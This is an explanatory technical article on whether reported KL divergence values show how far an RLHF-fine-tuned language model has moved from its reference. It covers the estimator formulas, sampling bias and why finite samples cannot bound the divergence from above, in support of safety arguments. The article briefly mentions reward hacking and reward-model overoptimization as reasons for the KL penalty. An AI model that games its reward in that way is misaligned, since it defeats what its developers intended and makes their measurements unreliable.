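# Do reported KL values measure how far a fine-tuned language model has moved from its reference?

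## What is the KL divergence from a reference model, and who relies on the number?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same set of outcomes. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as one of them puts probability where the other puts little. People who train language models report the divergence between a trained model and a fixed earlier version, the reference model, to describe how much a round of training has changed the model. Some people also use the reported value in safety arguments as a limit on what the training can have changed.

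A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prefix (the prompt plus the response so far), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. A model and a prompt therefore define a distribution over complete responses, and we can measure how far apart two models' distributions are on the same prompt.

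### Fine-tuning and the reference model

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already produces fluent text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, developers train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The language model being adjusted is called the policy, written π.

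The reward model only approximates human judgment, and it was trained on a limited range of responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of summarization policies, optimizing each more strongly against the same reward model, and asked people to rate the results. The summaries improved at first but got worse with more optimization, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

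The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, π_ref. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set up the version that most later work copies. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy trains on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score and β, the KL penalty coefficient, sets the price of moving. The logarithm is the log-ratio: the log of the probability the policy gives the response, minus the log of the probability the reference gives it. Its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence from the reference.

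Ziegler and colleagues used the KL term to keep the policy's outputs varied and within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, the term also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the human raters judged only style.

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model from the previous training stage, though it can be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. So a small KL value may reflect only the change made in the last part of a model's training.

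### The definition, worked by hand

For one prompt x, the KL divergence from the reference is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The sum runs over every possible response and weights each log-ratio by the probability the policy gives that response. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A published figure is normally the average of this sum over a set of prompts that the developers chose.

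Suppose that only two responses are possible, "yes" and "no". The reference gives them equal probability, (0.5, 0.5), and the policy gives (0.9, 0.1). Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The KL divergence is never negative, but a single log-ratio can be. One response drawn from this policy has a log-ratio of either 0.588 or −1.609, never 0.368.

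The same two outcomes show what β does. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the policy that maximizes the penalized reward. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0, the policy (0.9, 0.1) is the optimum at β ≈ 0.455. Halving β moves the optimum to about (0.988, 0.012), where the KL is 0.627 nats. In practice, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to steer the KL towards a target. The targets were 6 nats for a model that wrote vivid descriptions and 10 nats for one that wrote cheerful text.

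KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the example gives KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.511 nats instead of 0.368, and the gap can be much wider. Suppose the reference gives a harmful response a probability of one in a billion, and the policy produces it 10% of the time but otherwise keeps the reference's proportions. KL(π‖π_ref) is then about 1.75 nats, while KL(π_ref‖π) is only about 0.11, because it is averaged over the reference's responses, which almost never include the harmful one.

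The names "forward" and "reverse" don't reliably identify the direction of a KL divergence. Lambert calls KL(π‖π_ref) the "reverse" KL, but Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls it the "forward" KL. The only safe convention is to write out the order of the arguments.

### From next tokens to whole responses

Because the probability of a response is a product of next-token probabilities, its log-ratio is a sum of next-token log-ratios. This leads to the chain rule for KL:

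KL(π‖π_ref) = the expected value, over responses y drawn from π, of Σ_t KL(π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t))

Here y_<t is the part of the response before token t. The per-response KL, which is the divergence between two distributions over whole responses, is the expected sum of the next-token divergences at each prefix of a response sampled from the policy.

Because the KL weights next-token differences by how often the policy produces each prefix, a large change in behavior after a rare prefix adds little to the total. Consider a two-token version of the example, with the first token as before. If the models agree on the second token after "yes" but differ by another 0.368 nats after "no", the per-response KL is 0.368 + 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.405 nats. If the same 0.368-nat difference occurs after "yes" instead, the per-response KL is 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.699 nats.

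Computing each next-token divergence exactly takes little compute, since both models already output a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Computing the divergence over whole responses exactly is much harder, because it means summing over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and had the policy write 24-token continuations, which allows roughly 7 × 10^112 different responses. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the set of responses is infinite when their length isn't fixed, and they see no reason to expect an efficient exact algorithm for neural language models. The chain rule does not remove the problem, because the number of prefixes also grows exponentially with length.

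Best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward, is a partial exception. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on n, gives an upper bound on its KL divergence from the reference. Nobody has such a formula for a model whose weights have changed.

People therefore report an estimate. They draw responses from the policy, compute log-ratios with one of several formulas, and average them. Amini and colleagues drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts from a small model they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, and estimated the divergence at 6.76. Few training reports use nearly that many samples per prompt.

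### Three uses of the figure

The KL term is a penalty used in training. Lambert describes it as the most popular form of regularization, present in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) say its main purpose is to limit the damage from errors in the reward model by keeping the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model was trained. The penalty also limits how much the policy can learn, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes an alternative with this drawback in mind. Code usually applies the penalty token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the common arrangement, in which the reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while each token has its own log-ratio penalty. A rough estimate of the KL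 may be enough for this purpose, since developers can judge the outcome by other means.

Researchers also use KL to measure how much optimization a policy has undergone. Ziegler and colleagues plotted reward against KL(π‖π_ref) and found that policies further from the reference earned more reward and wrote less natural text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who described KL as "a resource to be spent", made the practice systematic in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized policies against the smaller models. When they plotted the gold score against the square root of the KL, it rose and then fell along smooth curves whose shape depended on the optimization method.

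KL divergence is also used to predict forgetting. Lambert reports that in work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), the divergence on the new task's prompts closely tracked the loss of older skills (R² = 0.96). Their formula uses KL(π_ref‖π), the opposite direction from the training penalty.

The third and most demanding use of the number is as a premise in a safety argument. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe and then criticize the intuition that if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the reference, a tight limit on KL(π‖π_ref) keeps it unlikely under the policy. Others have proved theorems based on this intuition. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) bounds a fine-tuned model's rate of harmful responses by the sum of the reference's rate, a term that grows with the average per-response KL, and the miss rate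 of a safety filter. Wahi bounds how far optimization can widen the gap between a proxy score and true quality, and qualifies the use of a KL penalty for this purpose with "assuming the KL is accurately evaluated".

Two other uses of KL can cause confusion. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses "training KL budget" to mean a setting to tune. The experimenters chose β by looking at the KL it produced, and within the range they allowed, larger divergences gave models that stayed safer after later fine-tuning. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), the KL that bounds the error from training on limited data compares two distributions over model parameters rather than responses.

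### What a budget argument assumes

For safety purposes, a KL budget is an upper limit on a policy's divergence from the reference, used as a premise about what the policy can do. Anyone who uses a reported KL value this way has to assume five things about it.

- The figure is an upper bound on the true divergence. An estimate from samples can come out too low, and an argument that needs a ceiling gets nothing from a number that may lie beneath the true value.
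- It refers to whole responses. Harm is usually a property of a complete answer, or of a long series of actions, and an average of 0.01 nats per token amounts to 20 nats over a response of 2,000 tokens.
- It runs in the direction KL(π‖π_ref). A small KL(π_ref‖π) is compatible with a one-in-a-billion response becoming common, as in the example above.
- It describes the distribution that users will meet. Sampling settings such as temperature, which makes a model's choices more or less random, change the distribution of responses even when the weights stay the same.
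- It covers the prompts that matter. An average over ordinary requests can be tiny while the policy behaves quite differently on the few prompts that a safety argument is about.

These assumptions can fail in ordinary practice. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small reasoning model with a KL penalty and logged low values throughout. They explained why those values do not limit the change in the model's rate of unsafe answers. Every training prompt included a safety instruction that users in plain chat would not supply, so the logged values did not measure divergence on the prompts those users would send. The training software also sampled tokens at a reduced temperature but computed the log-ratios without it, so the values were not unbiased estimates of the divergence even on the training prompts.

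A budget argument also depends on the reference model, since staying close to π_ref is reassuring only if π_ref behaves acceptably. Cohen and colleagues show that this reassurance cannot be inferred from the reference's resemblance to a trusted source, such as careful human writers. Suppose the trusted source never takes a certain action, the reference imitates the source almost perfectly but takes that action on rare occasions, and the policy equals the reference. The policy's divergence from the reference is then zero and the trusted source's divergence from the reference is tiny, but the policy's divergence from the trusted source is infinite.

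## How accurate are the formulas that estimate KL from samples?

Programs that log a KL value differ in which function of the log-ratio they average. In *Approximating KL Divergence*, a post on his personal website, Schulman (2020) compared three candidates, which he named k1, k2 and k3. He assumed that a program can look up the probability of each sampled outcome but can't sum over all outcomes. The sum may take too much computation, or the code may store only the probability of the sampled outcome.

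### k1, k2 and k3

Draw a response y from the policy and let r = π_ref(y)/π(y). This is the ratio inside the log-ratio turned upside down, so the log-ratio equals −log r. The formulas are

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = −log r + (r − 1)

They work equally well for single tokens, with next-token probabilities in place of response probabilities.

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true value. k1 is unbiased because the mean log-ratio over the policy's responses is the definition of KL(π‖π_ref). k3 adds the term r − 1, which has mean zero under the policy:

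Σ_y π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ_y π_ref(y) = 1

k3 has the same mean as k1 if the policy gives some probability to every response that the reference can produce. Otherwise, the mean of k3 falls below the KL by the total probability that the reference gives to responses the policy can't produce. Sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens can cause this.

k3 is also never negative. The slope of r − 1 − log r is 1 − 1/r, which is negative when r is below 1 and positive when r is above 1. The expression therefore has its minimum at r = 1, where it equals zero.

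k2 is never negative either, since it is a square, but its mean is not the KL. For the policy (0.9, 0.1) and the reference (0.5, 0.5), the formulas give these values in nats:

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" (probability 0.9) | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| "no" (probability 0.1) | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Mean | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |
| Standard deviation | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The mean of k2 is 23% too low here, but it was 25% too high when Schulman compared two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means one unit apart, for which the KL is 0.5. A k2 figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the KL. When he moved the means to 0.1 apart, the bias shrank to 0.2%, because k2 and the KL agree to second order when two distributions are close.

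A biased formula can be more accurate than an unbiased one when the sample is small. In the table, k2 has half the standard deviation of k3, and with fewer than about 50 responses, its average has a lower mean squared error as an estimate of 0.368. With more responses, the bias of k2 outweighs its smaller spread, and k3 is more accurate.

### Why the advantage of k3 depends on closeness

k3 has a reputation for being both unbiased and precise, but in the table it is no more precise than k1. Getting the standard error (the standard deviation of the average) down to a tenth of the true value takes about 320 responses with k1 and 335 with k3.

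When the policy is closer to the reference, at (0.55, 0.45), the KL falls to 0.0050 nats. The standard deviation of k1 is 0.0998, about twenty times the KL itself. The standard deviation of k3 is 0.00067, about 150 times smaller than that of k1. Reaching the same relative precision now takes roughly 40,000 responses with k1 and two with k3.

When the two models are close, r = 1 + δ with δ small, and k1 = −log r is approximately −δ + δ²/2. The −δ term is much larger than δ²/2, and it is positive for some responses and negative for others. k3 adds r − 1 = δ, which cancels that term and leaves about δ²/2. The KL is the mean of roughly δ²/2, so k3 is about the right size on every draw, while k1 must be averaged over many draws before its positive and negative values cancel. The standard deviation of k1 is about √(2·KL), which shrinks more slowly than the KL does. At a KL of 0.01 nats per token,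 k1 would need about 20,000 independent tokens to bring the standard error down to 10% of the KL.

The 150-fold gain is unusually large because, with two nearly equal outcomes, k3 takes almost the same value for both. Schulman's test with means 0.1 apart has the same KL, 0.005, but k3 cut the standard deviation only about 14-fold, from 20 times the KL to 1.42 times. At a KL of 0.5, k3 cut it only from 2 times the KL to 1.7 times.

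The reason is how much of the correction k3 applies. The estimate k1 + λ(r − 1) is unbiased for any number λ, and one value of λ minimizes its variance. Schulman found that value hard to calculate and chose λ = 1 for k3, which guarantees that the estimate is never negative. In the (0.55, 0.45) example, the best λ is 0.993, so λ = 1 is nearly perfect. In the (0.9, 0.1) example, the best λ is 0.494, which would give exactly 0.368 for both responses and so have zero variance. Using λ = 1 there applies about twice the correction needed and produces an error of about the original size in the opposite direction.

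Amini and colleagues derived the covariance between k1 and the correction, from which a general condition follows:

Var(k3) = Var(k1) + Var(r) − 2 [KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)]

k3 is more precise than k1 only if the variance of r is less than twice the sum of the two divergences. For pairs of normal distributions like Schulman's, the variance of r grows exponentially with the KL, and k3 becomes the worse choice above about 0.63 nats. Whole-response divergences are often much larger than that, like the targets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set.

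k2 is also a poor choice at such distances. If the log-ratio has a mean of 6.7 nats and a standard deviation of 3.3, which are typical values from an experiment described below, the mean of k2 is about 28.

### Negative estimates

A true KL is never negative, but an average of k1 values can be. For the (0.55, 0.45) policy, the average of k1 over 100 responses has a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.010, so sampling noise alone makes it negative about 31% of the time. Decoding settings can also push the average below zero, and taking more samples doesn't fix that.

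Zhang (2026) warns in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that clipping negative estimates to zero makes the estimator biased. Underestimates normally balance overestimates on average, and clipping shrinks only the underestimates. In the example with 100 responses, it raises the expected estimate from 0.0050 to about 0.0070 nats.

The error is far larger when a program clips negative per-token log-ratios to zero before averaging. With the same two distributions at every token, the clipped mean is 0.55 × 0.0953 = 0.052 nats, about ten times the true value. Over 1,000 tokens, the total would be 52 nats instead of 5.

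The size of the upward bias depends on the number of samples, so a run logged with small batches would seem to have moved further than an identical run logged with large ones. The bias can therefore be a problem even in an argument that needs only an upper limit. An analyst can avoid negative estimates by using more samples or a formula that is non-negative by construction.

### Summing over the whole vocabulary

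Schulman assumes that the sum is too large to compute, which is true for whole responses but not for single tokens. The exact next-token estimator samples a response from the policy, computes the next-token divergence at each prefix of the response by summing over the whole vocabulary, and adds up the results. By the chain rule, the total is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence over whole responses. It can't be negative, because each term is itself a KL divergence.

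Amini and colleagues proposed this estimator for language models. They call it Rao-Blackwellized, after a general statistical method that replaces a random quantity with its average given some of the information. The estimator replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token with the average log-ratio over all tokens that could have come next.

In the two-token example, the models agree on the second token after "yes" and differ by 0.368 nats after "no". The true per-response KL is 0.405. The exact next-token estimator gives 0.368 for a response that starts with "yes" and 0.736 for one that starts with "no". Its standard deviation is 0.11, compared with 0.59 for k1. The remaining spread comes entirely from which prefixes the sampled response passes through, which summing over the vocabulary does not reduce.

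At any single position, the exact estimator's variance is no higher than that of the sampled token's log-ratio. The log-ratio equals D + e, where D is the exact divergence at that prefix and e is the deviation caused by the particular token sampled. Because e has mean zero given the prefix, the variance of the log-ratio is the variance of D plus the average variance of e. The exact estimator uses only D, which removes the second term.

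Amini and colleagues stated a false theorem that extends this result to whole responses, with variance never higher than that of k1. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), including two of the original three authors, published a counterexample with two-token responses in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*.

Their policy writes "ax" or "bx", each with probability 1/2. The reference writes "ax" with probability 1/4, "bx" with 1/4 and "bz" with 1/2. Both of the policy's responses have a log-ratio of log 2, so k1 is always 0.693 and has no variance. The exact estimator starts with the first-token divergence, 0.144. After "a", both models always write "x", so the second token adds nothing. After "b", the reference gives "x" a 1/3 chance, which adds log 3, or 1.099. The estimate is therefore either 0.144 or 1.242, with the correct mean but a standard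 deviation of 0.55.

In this example, a high log-ratio on the first token always comes with a low one on the second. The two offset each other in k1, but averaging over the first token removes this effect. The original proof leaves out the covariances between positions because it replaces the response with an independent copy for each position.

Re and colleagues compared the two estimators in eight settings, with 512 prompts in each. The exact estimator had lower variance overall in every setting, but k1 had lower variance on 1.5% of individual prompts. For Tülu-3, an open 8-billion-parameter chat model, k1 had lower variance on 12.3% of prompts. On the prompts where k1 did better, the exact estimator's variance was typically about 13% higher than k1's.

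The exact estimator's advantage over k1 varied widely. With responses of up to 256 tokens, its variance was 86% of k1's for a fine-tuned GPT-2, 77% for Tülu-3 and 32% for Gemma-2, Google's 9-billion-parameter open model, after three rounds of preference training. Between consecutive rounds of Gemma-2's training, it was only 6% to 11% of k1's, so k1 would need roughly 9 to 17 times as many responses to be as precise. The advantage was larger when the two models were closer, as with k3.

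Re and colleagues also proposed mixing k1 with the exact estimator in proportions fitted to the data. With the ideal proportions, the mixture's variance is never higher than k1's. On the prompts where the exact estimator had done worse than k1, the fitted mixture reduced the median variance to 97% of k1's.

### What the formulas gave on a real model

Amini and colleagues measured the 6.76 nats while comparing these formulas. Their reference model was a GPT-2 already trained on IMDB film reviews. They fine-tuned it with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. A sentiment classifier picked the more positive response in each pair. For the evaluation, they used the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations of each.

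Re and colleagues repeated the experiment with a policy they trained with the same recipe. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, in nats, of estimates that each use one response per prompt.

| Formula | Amini and colleagues | Re and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.69 ± 3.32 |
| k3, on whole responses | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.47 ± 35.67 |
| Exact next-token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.69 ± 2.05 |
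| Fitted mixture of k1 and exact next-token | not tested | 6.69 ± 1.90 |

The standard deviations in the two columns differ by a factor of roughly 14 to 21. This is about what would be expected if the left column describes an average over all 512 prompts and the right column describes a single response, since √512 is 22.6. If so, the ± 0.16 is small mostly because of averaging over prompts, and for any one prompt, k1 on one response is uncertain by about half the value it estimates.

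In both experiments, the exact next-token estimator was the most precise of the standard formulas, and k3 was less precise than k1 by a factor of more than ten. When Amini and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt, k3 still had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 0.05 for k1 and 0.03 for the exact estimator. The instability was worst for prompts where the opening of the review was neutral or negative.

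Amini and colleagues also tested whether a more precise estimator improves training. They ran RLHF on the film-review task five times with the KL gradient estimated from k1 and five times with the vocabulary sum. Reward and KL varied widely across the k1 runs, while all five vocabulary-sum runs reached high reward with moderate KL.

They then trained 18 models with each method, varying β from 0.01 to 0.1, and looked for the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The vocabulary sum produced 76% of these, and 95% of those with a KL below 5. These results come from one small model and one task. They also concern the gradient of the estimate, which can behave quite differently from its value. For example, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) points out that token-level losses give at best part of the gradient of the per-response KL.

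### Why the mean of k3 came out low

k3 is unbiased, and yet its mean over two million responses was 6.28 when k1 and the exact estimator both gave 6.76. Amini and colleagues put this down to numerical instability in computing r − 1. There is another explanation, which I think fits the numbers better: the sample did not contain the rare responses on which k3 depends.

The k1 and k3 averages use the same responses, so k3 minus k1 equals the sample average of r, minus one. The true mean of r is 1, but r averaged 0.52 in the sample of Amini and colleagues, where the gap was −0.48, and 0.78 in the repeat by Re and colleagues, where the gap was −0.22.

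An extreme case shows how a missing tail produces such a gap. Suppose the reference chooses between two responses with equal probability, and training reduces the probability of one of them to one in a million. The KL is 0.693 nats. The common response has r = 0.5, so k3 gives 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193. The rare one has r = 500,000, and k3 gives about 500,000. k3's expected value is correct, but a sample of 4,000 responses has a 99.6% chance of containing only the common one. k3 then equals 0.193 on every draw, which is 72% too low, and the sample variance is zero, so it doesn't reveal the error. k1 gives 0.693 on the same draws.

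The film-review policy is a milder version of this case. If the log-ratio of a whole response is roughly normal with mean 6.76, its standard deviation must be about 3.7 for r to average 1, which is fairly close to the 3.32 that Re and colleagues measured. Under that assumption, half of the mean of r comes from responses with log-ratios below −6.76, which the policy produces about once in 8,500 draws. A sample of 4,000 has a 62% chance of containing none. Pooling samples from 512 prompts partly makes up for this, but such responses are much rarer for prompts with larger divergences.

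Amini and colleagues attribute the high variance of k3 to these responses, which are negative reviews that are likely under the reference and very unlikely under the policy. The same responses can explain the low mean. Rounding errors explain it less well, because random errors in the log-probabilities would tend to raise the average of r, as would numerical overflow. Rounding could lower the average only if the code capped or discarded large ratios. Recomputing the same log-ratios at higher precision would show whether rounding lowered the mean.

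The reported standard deviation of 2.54 comes from the same sample, so it also leaves out the missing responses. It therefore can't rule out a sampling explanation, even though dividing it by √4,000 gives a standard error of 0.04, which makes the shortfall twelve standard errors.

A typical k3 estimate computed on whole responses is lower than the true divergence, so it can make a model appear to be within a KL budget that it has exceeded. A program that logs k3 can also log k1 from the same samples as a check, with little extra computation. A k3 average well below the k1 average is a sign that the sample lacks responses the reference favors.

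### Does the problem affect k3 on single tokens?

Few training programs compute k3 on whole responses. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) explains that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning models, applies k3 to each token separately. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, using the log-ratio of the whole response.

The difference matters because r for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, and products of many random factors have very long tails, much longer than those of sums. Take a response of 50 tokens, the length Re and colleagues used to match the original experiment. If the 6.76 nats are spread evenly over independent tokens with normal log-ratios, each token contributes 0.135 nats, well inside the range where k3 helps. The standard deviation for the whole response is then about 3.7 with k1, 860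 with k3 applied to the whole response, and 1.4 with k3 applied to each token and summed.

So the poor results for k3 in the film-review experiments don't show that the usual token-by-token version of k3 is unreliable. That version should be much more accurate than k1 if training has changed the next-token probabilities slightly at many positions.

But real changes may not be spread evenly across tokens. A policy may have learned to begin almost every answer the same way and to avoid an opening that the reference uses half the time. The one-in-a-million example then applies to the token at that position, and k3 gives 0.193 nats instead of 0.693 in nearly every sample. Even if the other positions are estimated well, the total is still half a nat too low.

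### Cheaper versions of the vocabulary sum

The exact next-token estimator avoids this failure at each prefix it evaluates because it sums over every token in the vocabulary, whether or not the policy samples it. The sum adds only a few operations per token, while computing that token's probability takes hundreds or thousands.

Memory is the harder constraint. Training with the exact sum requires both models' outputs for the whole vocabulary at every position, and Zhang and Ba report that typical vocabularies have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per entry, the outputs for a 2,000-token response take 0.6 gigabytes per model. Programs therefore often keep only the sampled token's probability.

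Zhang and Ba compromise by summing exactly over the k tokens with the highest probability under the policy and estimating the rest from one extra token. They draw that token from the remaining vocabulary in proportion to the policy's probabilities, and multiply its log-ratio by the total probability of the remaining vocabulary. The estimate is unbiased for every k. It equals the exact sum when k is the vocabulary size, and k1 on a freshly drawn token when k = 0. The token already in the response could replace the extra one, but it is usually among the top k, where it gives no information about the remaining vocabulary. Zhang and Ba prove that using it gives a higher variance.

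Some programs may drop the tail. In Zhang and Ba's experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions using a search engine, this made almost no difference to training. With k = 32 and the divergence KL(π_ref‖π), average accuracy was 42.2% without the tail term and 42.3% with it. But accuracy on questions tests the training method, and is weak evidence of whether the truncated sum is a good measurement.

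When used to measure KL, a sum over only the top k tokens can be too high or too low. For the policy (0.9, 0.1) and the reference (0.5, 0.5), keeping only the top token gives 0.529 nats, against a true value of 0.368. For the policy (0.55, 0.45) and the reference (0.9, 0.1), it gives −0.271, against a true value of 0.406. The error is smaller when the top k tokens hold nearly all the probability under both models, but without more information about the remaining tokens, the truncated sum is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true KL.

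Zhang studies a method that avoids summing over the vocabulary. At each prefix of the response, the program draws M additional tokens from the distribution that generated the response and averages their log-ratios. It generates no text after these tokens and stores only M token identities and probabilities per position. The average is unbiased for any M, though it can be negative. As M increases, the noise from the choice of token shrinks towards zero and the average approaches the exact next-token value, but the noise from the choice of prefixes remains, as it does with the exact sum.

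He also analyzes a different treatment of the tail, which merges all tokens outside the top K into a single category and compares the two models' total probabilities for it. Zhang's divergence runs from the model that generated the data to the model in training, but the same identity holds for KL(π‖π_ref). The merged sum falls short of the exact divergence by

π(tail) · KL(π(·|tail) ‖ π_ref(·|tail))

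which is the tail's probability under the policy times the divergence between the two models within the tail. The merged sum is therefore never too high, and it is exact when the tail contains one token. Suppose the tail holds 1% of the probability under both models, and the policy has moved all of that 1% onto a token to which the reference gives only a millionth of it. If the models agree on the top K tokens, the merged sum is zero, while the true divergence at that prefix is 0.14 nats.

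## How much divergence can a finite sample miss?

A KL budget needs an upper bound on the true divergence, and even an unbiased estimate can fall below the true value. We can't get an upper bound from samples alone unless something limits how large a log-ratio can be.

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 responses from the policy and a behavior never appears. If the policy produces it with probability p, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is 0.3%. At 95% confidence, the developer can say only that p is below about 0.3%. For N responses, this upper limit is roughly 3/N.

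A behavior adds its probability times its log-ratio to the KL. If the probability is 0.3%, a log-ratio of 10 nats adds 0.03 nats, which hardly matters, but a log-ratio of 1,000 nats adds 3 nats.

Long responses can have log-ratios that large. Suppose both models begin a response with the same rare phrase 0.3% of the time. The policy then outputs a 500-token passage it memorized in training, while the reference gives the passage's tokens an average log-probability of −2, so the log-ratio is about 1,000 nats. The exact next-token estimator misses this difference as often as k1 does, because the models' next-token distributions differ only after the phrase, and a sample may contain no response that begins with it.

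Released models have behaviors that small samples miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained chat models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Part of the rise may come from the switch to random sampling, and the experiment did not measure log-ratios.

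### Why samples give a lower bound but no upper bound

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no useful confidence interval for a mean exists without some restriction on the distribution. Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, state that the result holds when every allowed distribution has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some allowed distribution, and any mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed. Under these conditions, a confidence set that contains the true mean with 95% probability also contains any other number with at least 95% probability.

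KL is never negative, so the second condition fails as stated. But an upper bound is still impossible for variables that are never negative, as Chen (2023) sets out to show in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*.

The following version for log-ratios is an original derivation. Suppose a rule turns N sampled log-ratios into an upper bound on the KL that holds with 95% probability for every pair of models. Given one pair, we can alter both models so that, with a small probability ε, the policy gives a new response with log-ratio L, while the log-ratios of the old responses stay the same. A large enough L pushes the KL above any chosen number M. But with probability (1 − ε)^N, a sample from the altered policy contains no new response and looks exactly like a sample from the original.

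The rule may fail on the altered pair at most 5% of the time, so on the original pair it gives a bound below M with probability at most 0.05/(1 − ε)^N. Since we can make M as large and ε as small as we like, the rule must return infinity on the original pair at least 95% of the time, even if that pair's KL is zero.

This argument applies only to rules that rely on sampled log-ratios. A developer may have other information, for example that the two models have identical weights. In general, though, bounding the log-ratios of unseen responses would require analyzing the networks themselves.

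Lower bounds on the KL are possible because negative log-ratios can reduce it by only a limited amount. The reference's probabilities sum to one, so it can't give much more probability than the policy to responses that the policy produces often. All negative log-ratios together therefore lower the KL by at most 1/e, or about 0.37 nats (again an original derivation). Positive log-ratios have no limit, because the reference can give a response an arbitrarily small probability.

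Suppose all 1,000 sampled responses have log-ratios of at least 50 nats. Then, at 95% confidence, at least 99.7% of the policy's responses have log-ratios that high. The remaining responses can lower the KL by at most 0.37 nats, so at the same confidence the KL is at least 0.997 × 50 − 0.37 = 49.5 nats. A developer can therefore use samples to show that a model has exceeded a KL budget, but not that it has stayed within one.

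*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests that give more refined lower bounds. They assume only that the values are never negative, so the variance may be infinite. Exact next-token estimates meet that condition. The interval in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) has both a lower and an upper bound, but the upper bound is calculated from each value's distance below a known maximum.

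### Caps on the log-ratio

If the reference gives every token a probability of at least p_min, no token's log-ratio can exceed log(1/p_min), and no response of at most T tokens can have a log-ratio above T · log(1/p_min). McAllester and Stratos (2020) use such a lower bound on token probability in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* to get a confidence interval for a model's average log loss. They note that a lower bound exists for any language model that ultimately falls back on a uniform distribution over characters.

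Most current models give every token some probability, but they set no floor, so it can be extremely small. A developer can create a floor by mixing the reference's next-token probabilities with a 1% share of a uniform distribution. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this caps the KL divergence at ln(150,000/0.01) ≈ 16.5 nats per token, or about 33,000 nats for a response of up to 2,000 tokens.

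This cap is far too loose to be useful with ordinary sample sizes. Jain and colleagues give two standard intervals for bounded variables, and the figures here apply them to exact next-token estimates, which lie between zero and the cap. Hoeffding's interval uses only the range. With 1,000 responses, its 95% margin is about 1,400 nats, and a margin of 1 nat would take 2 billion responses. The empirical Bernstein interval also uses the sample variance. Even if that variance is tiny, the margin with 1,000 responses is about 340 nats, and a margin of 1 nat takes about 340,000 responses.

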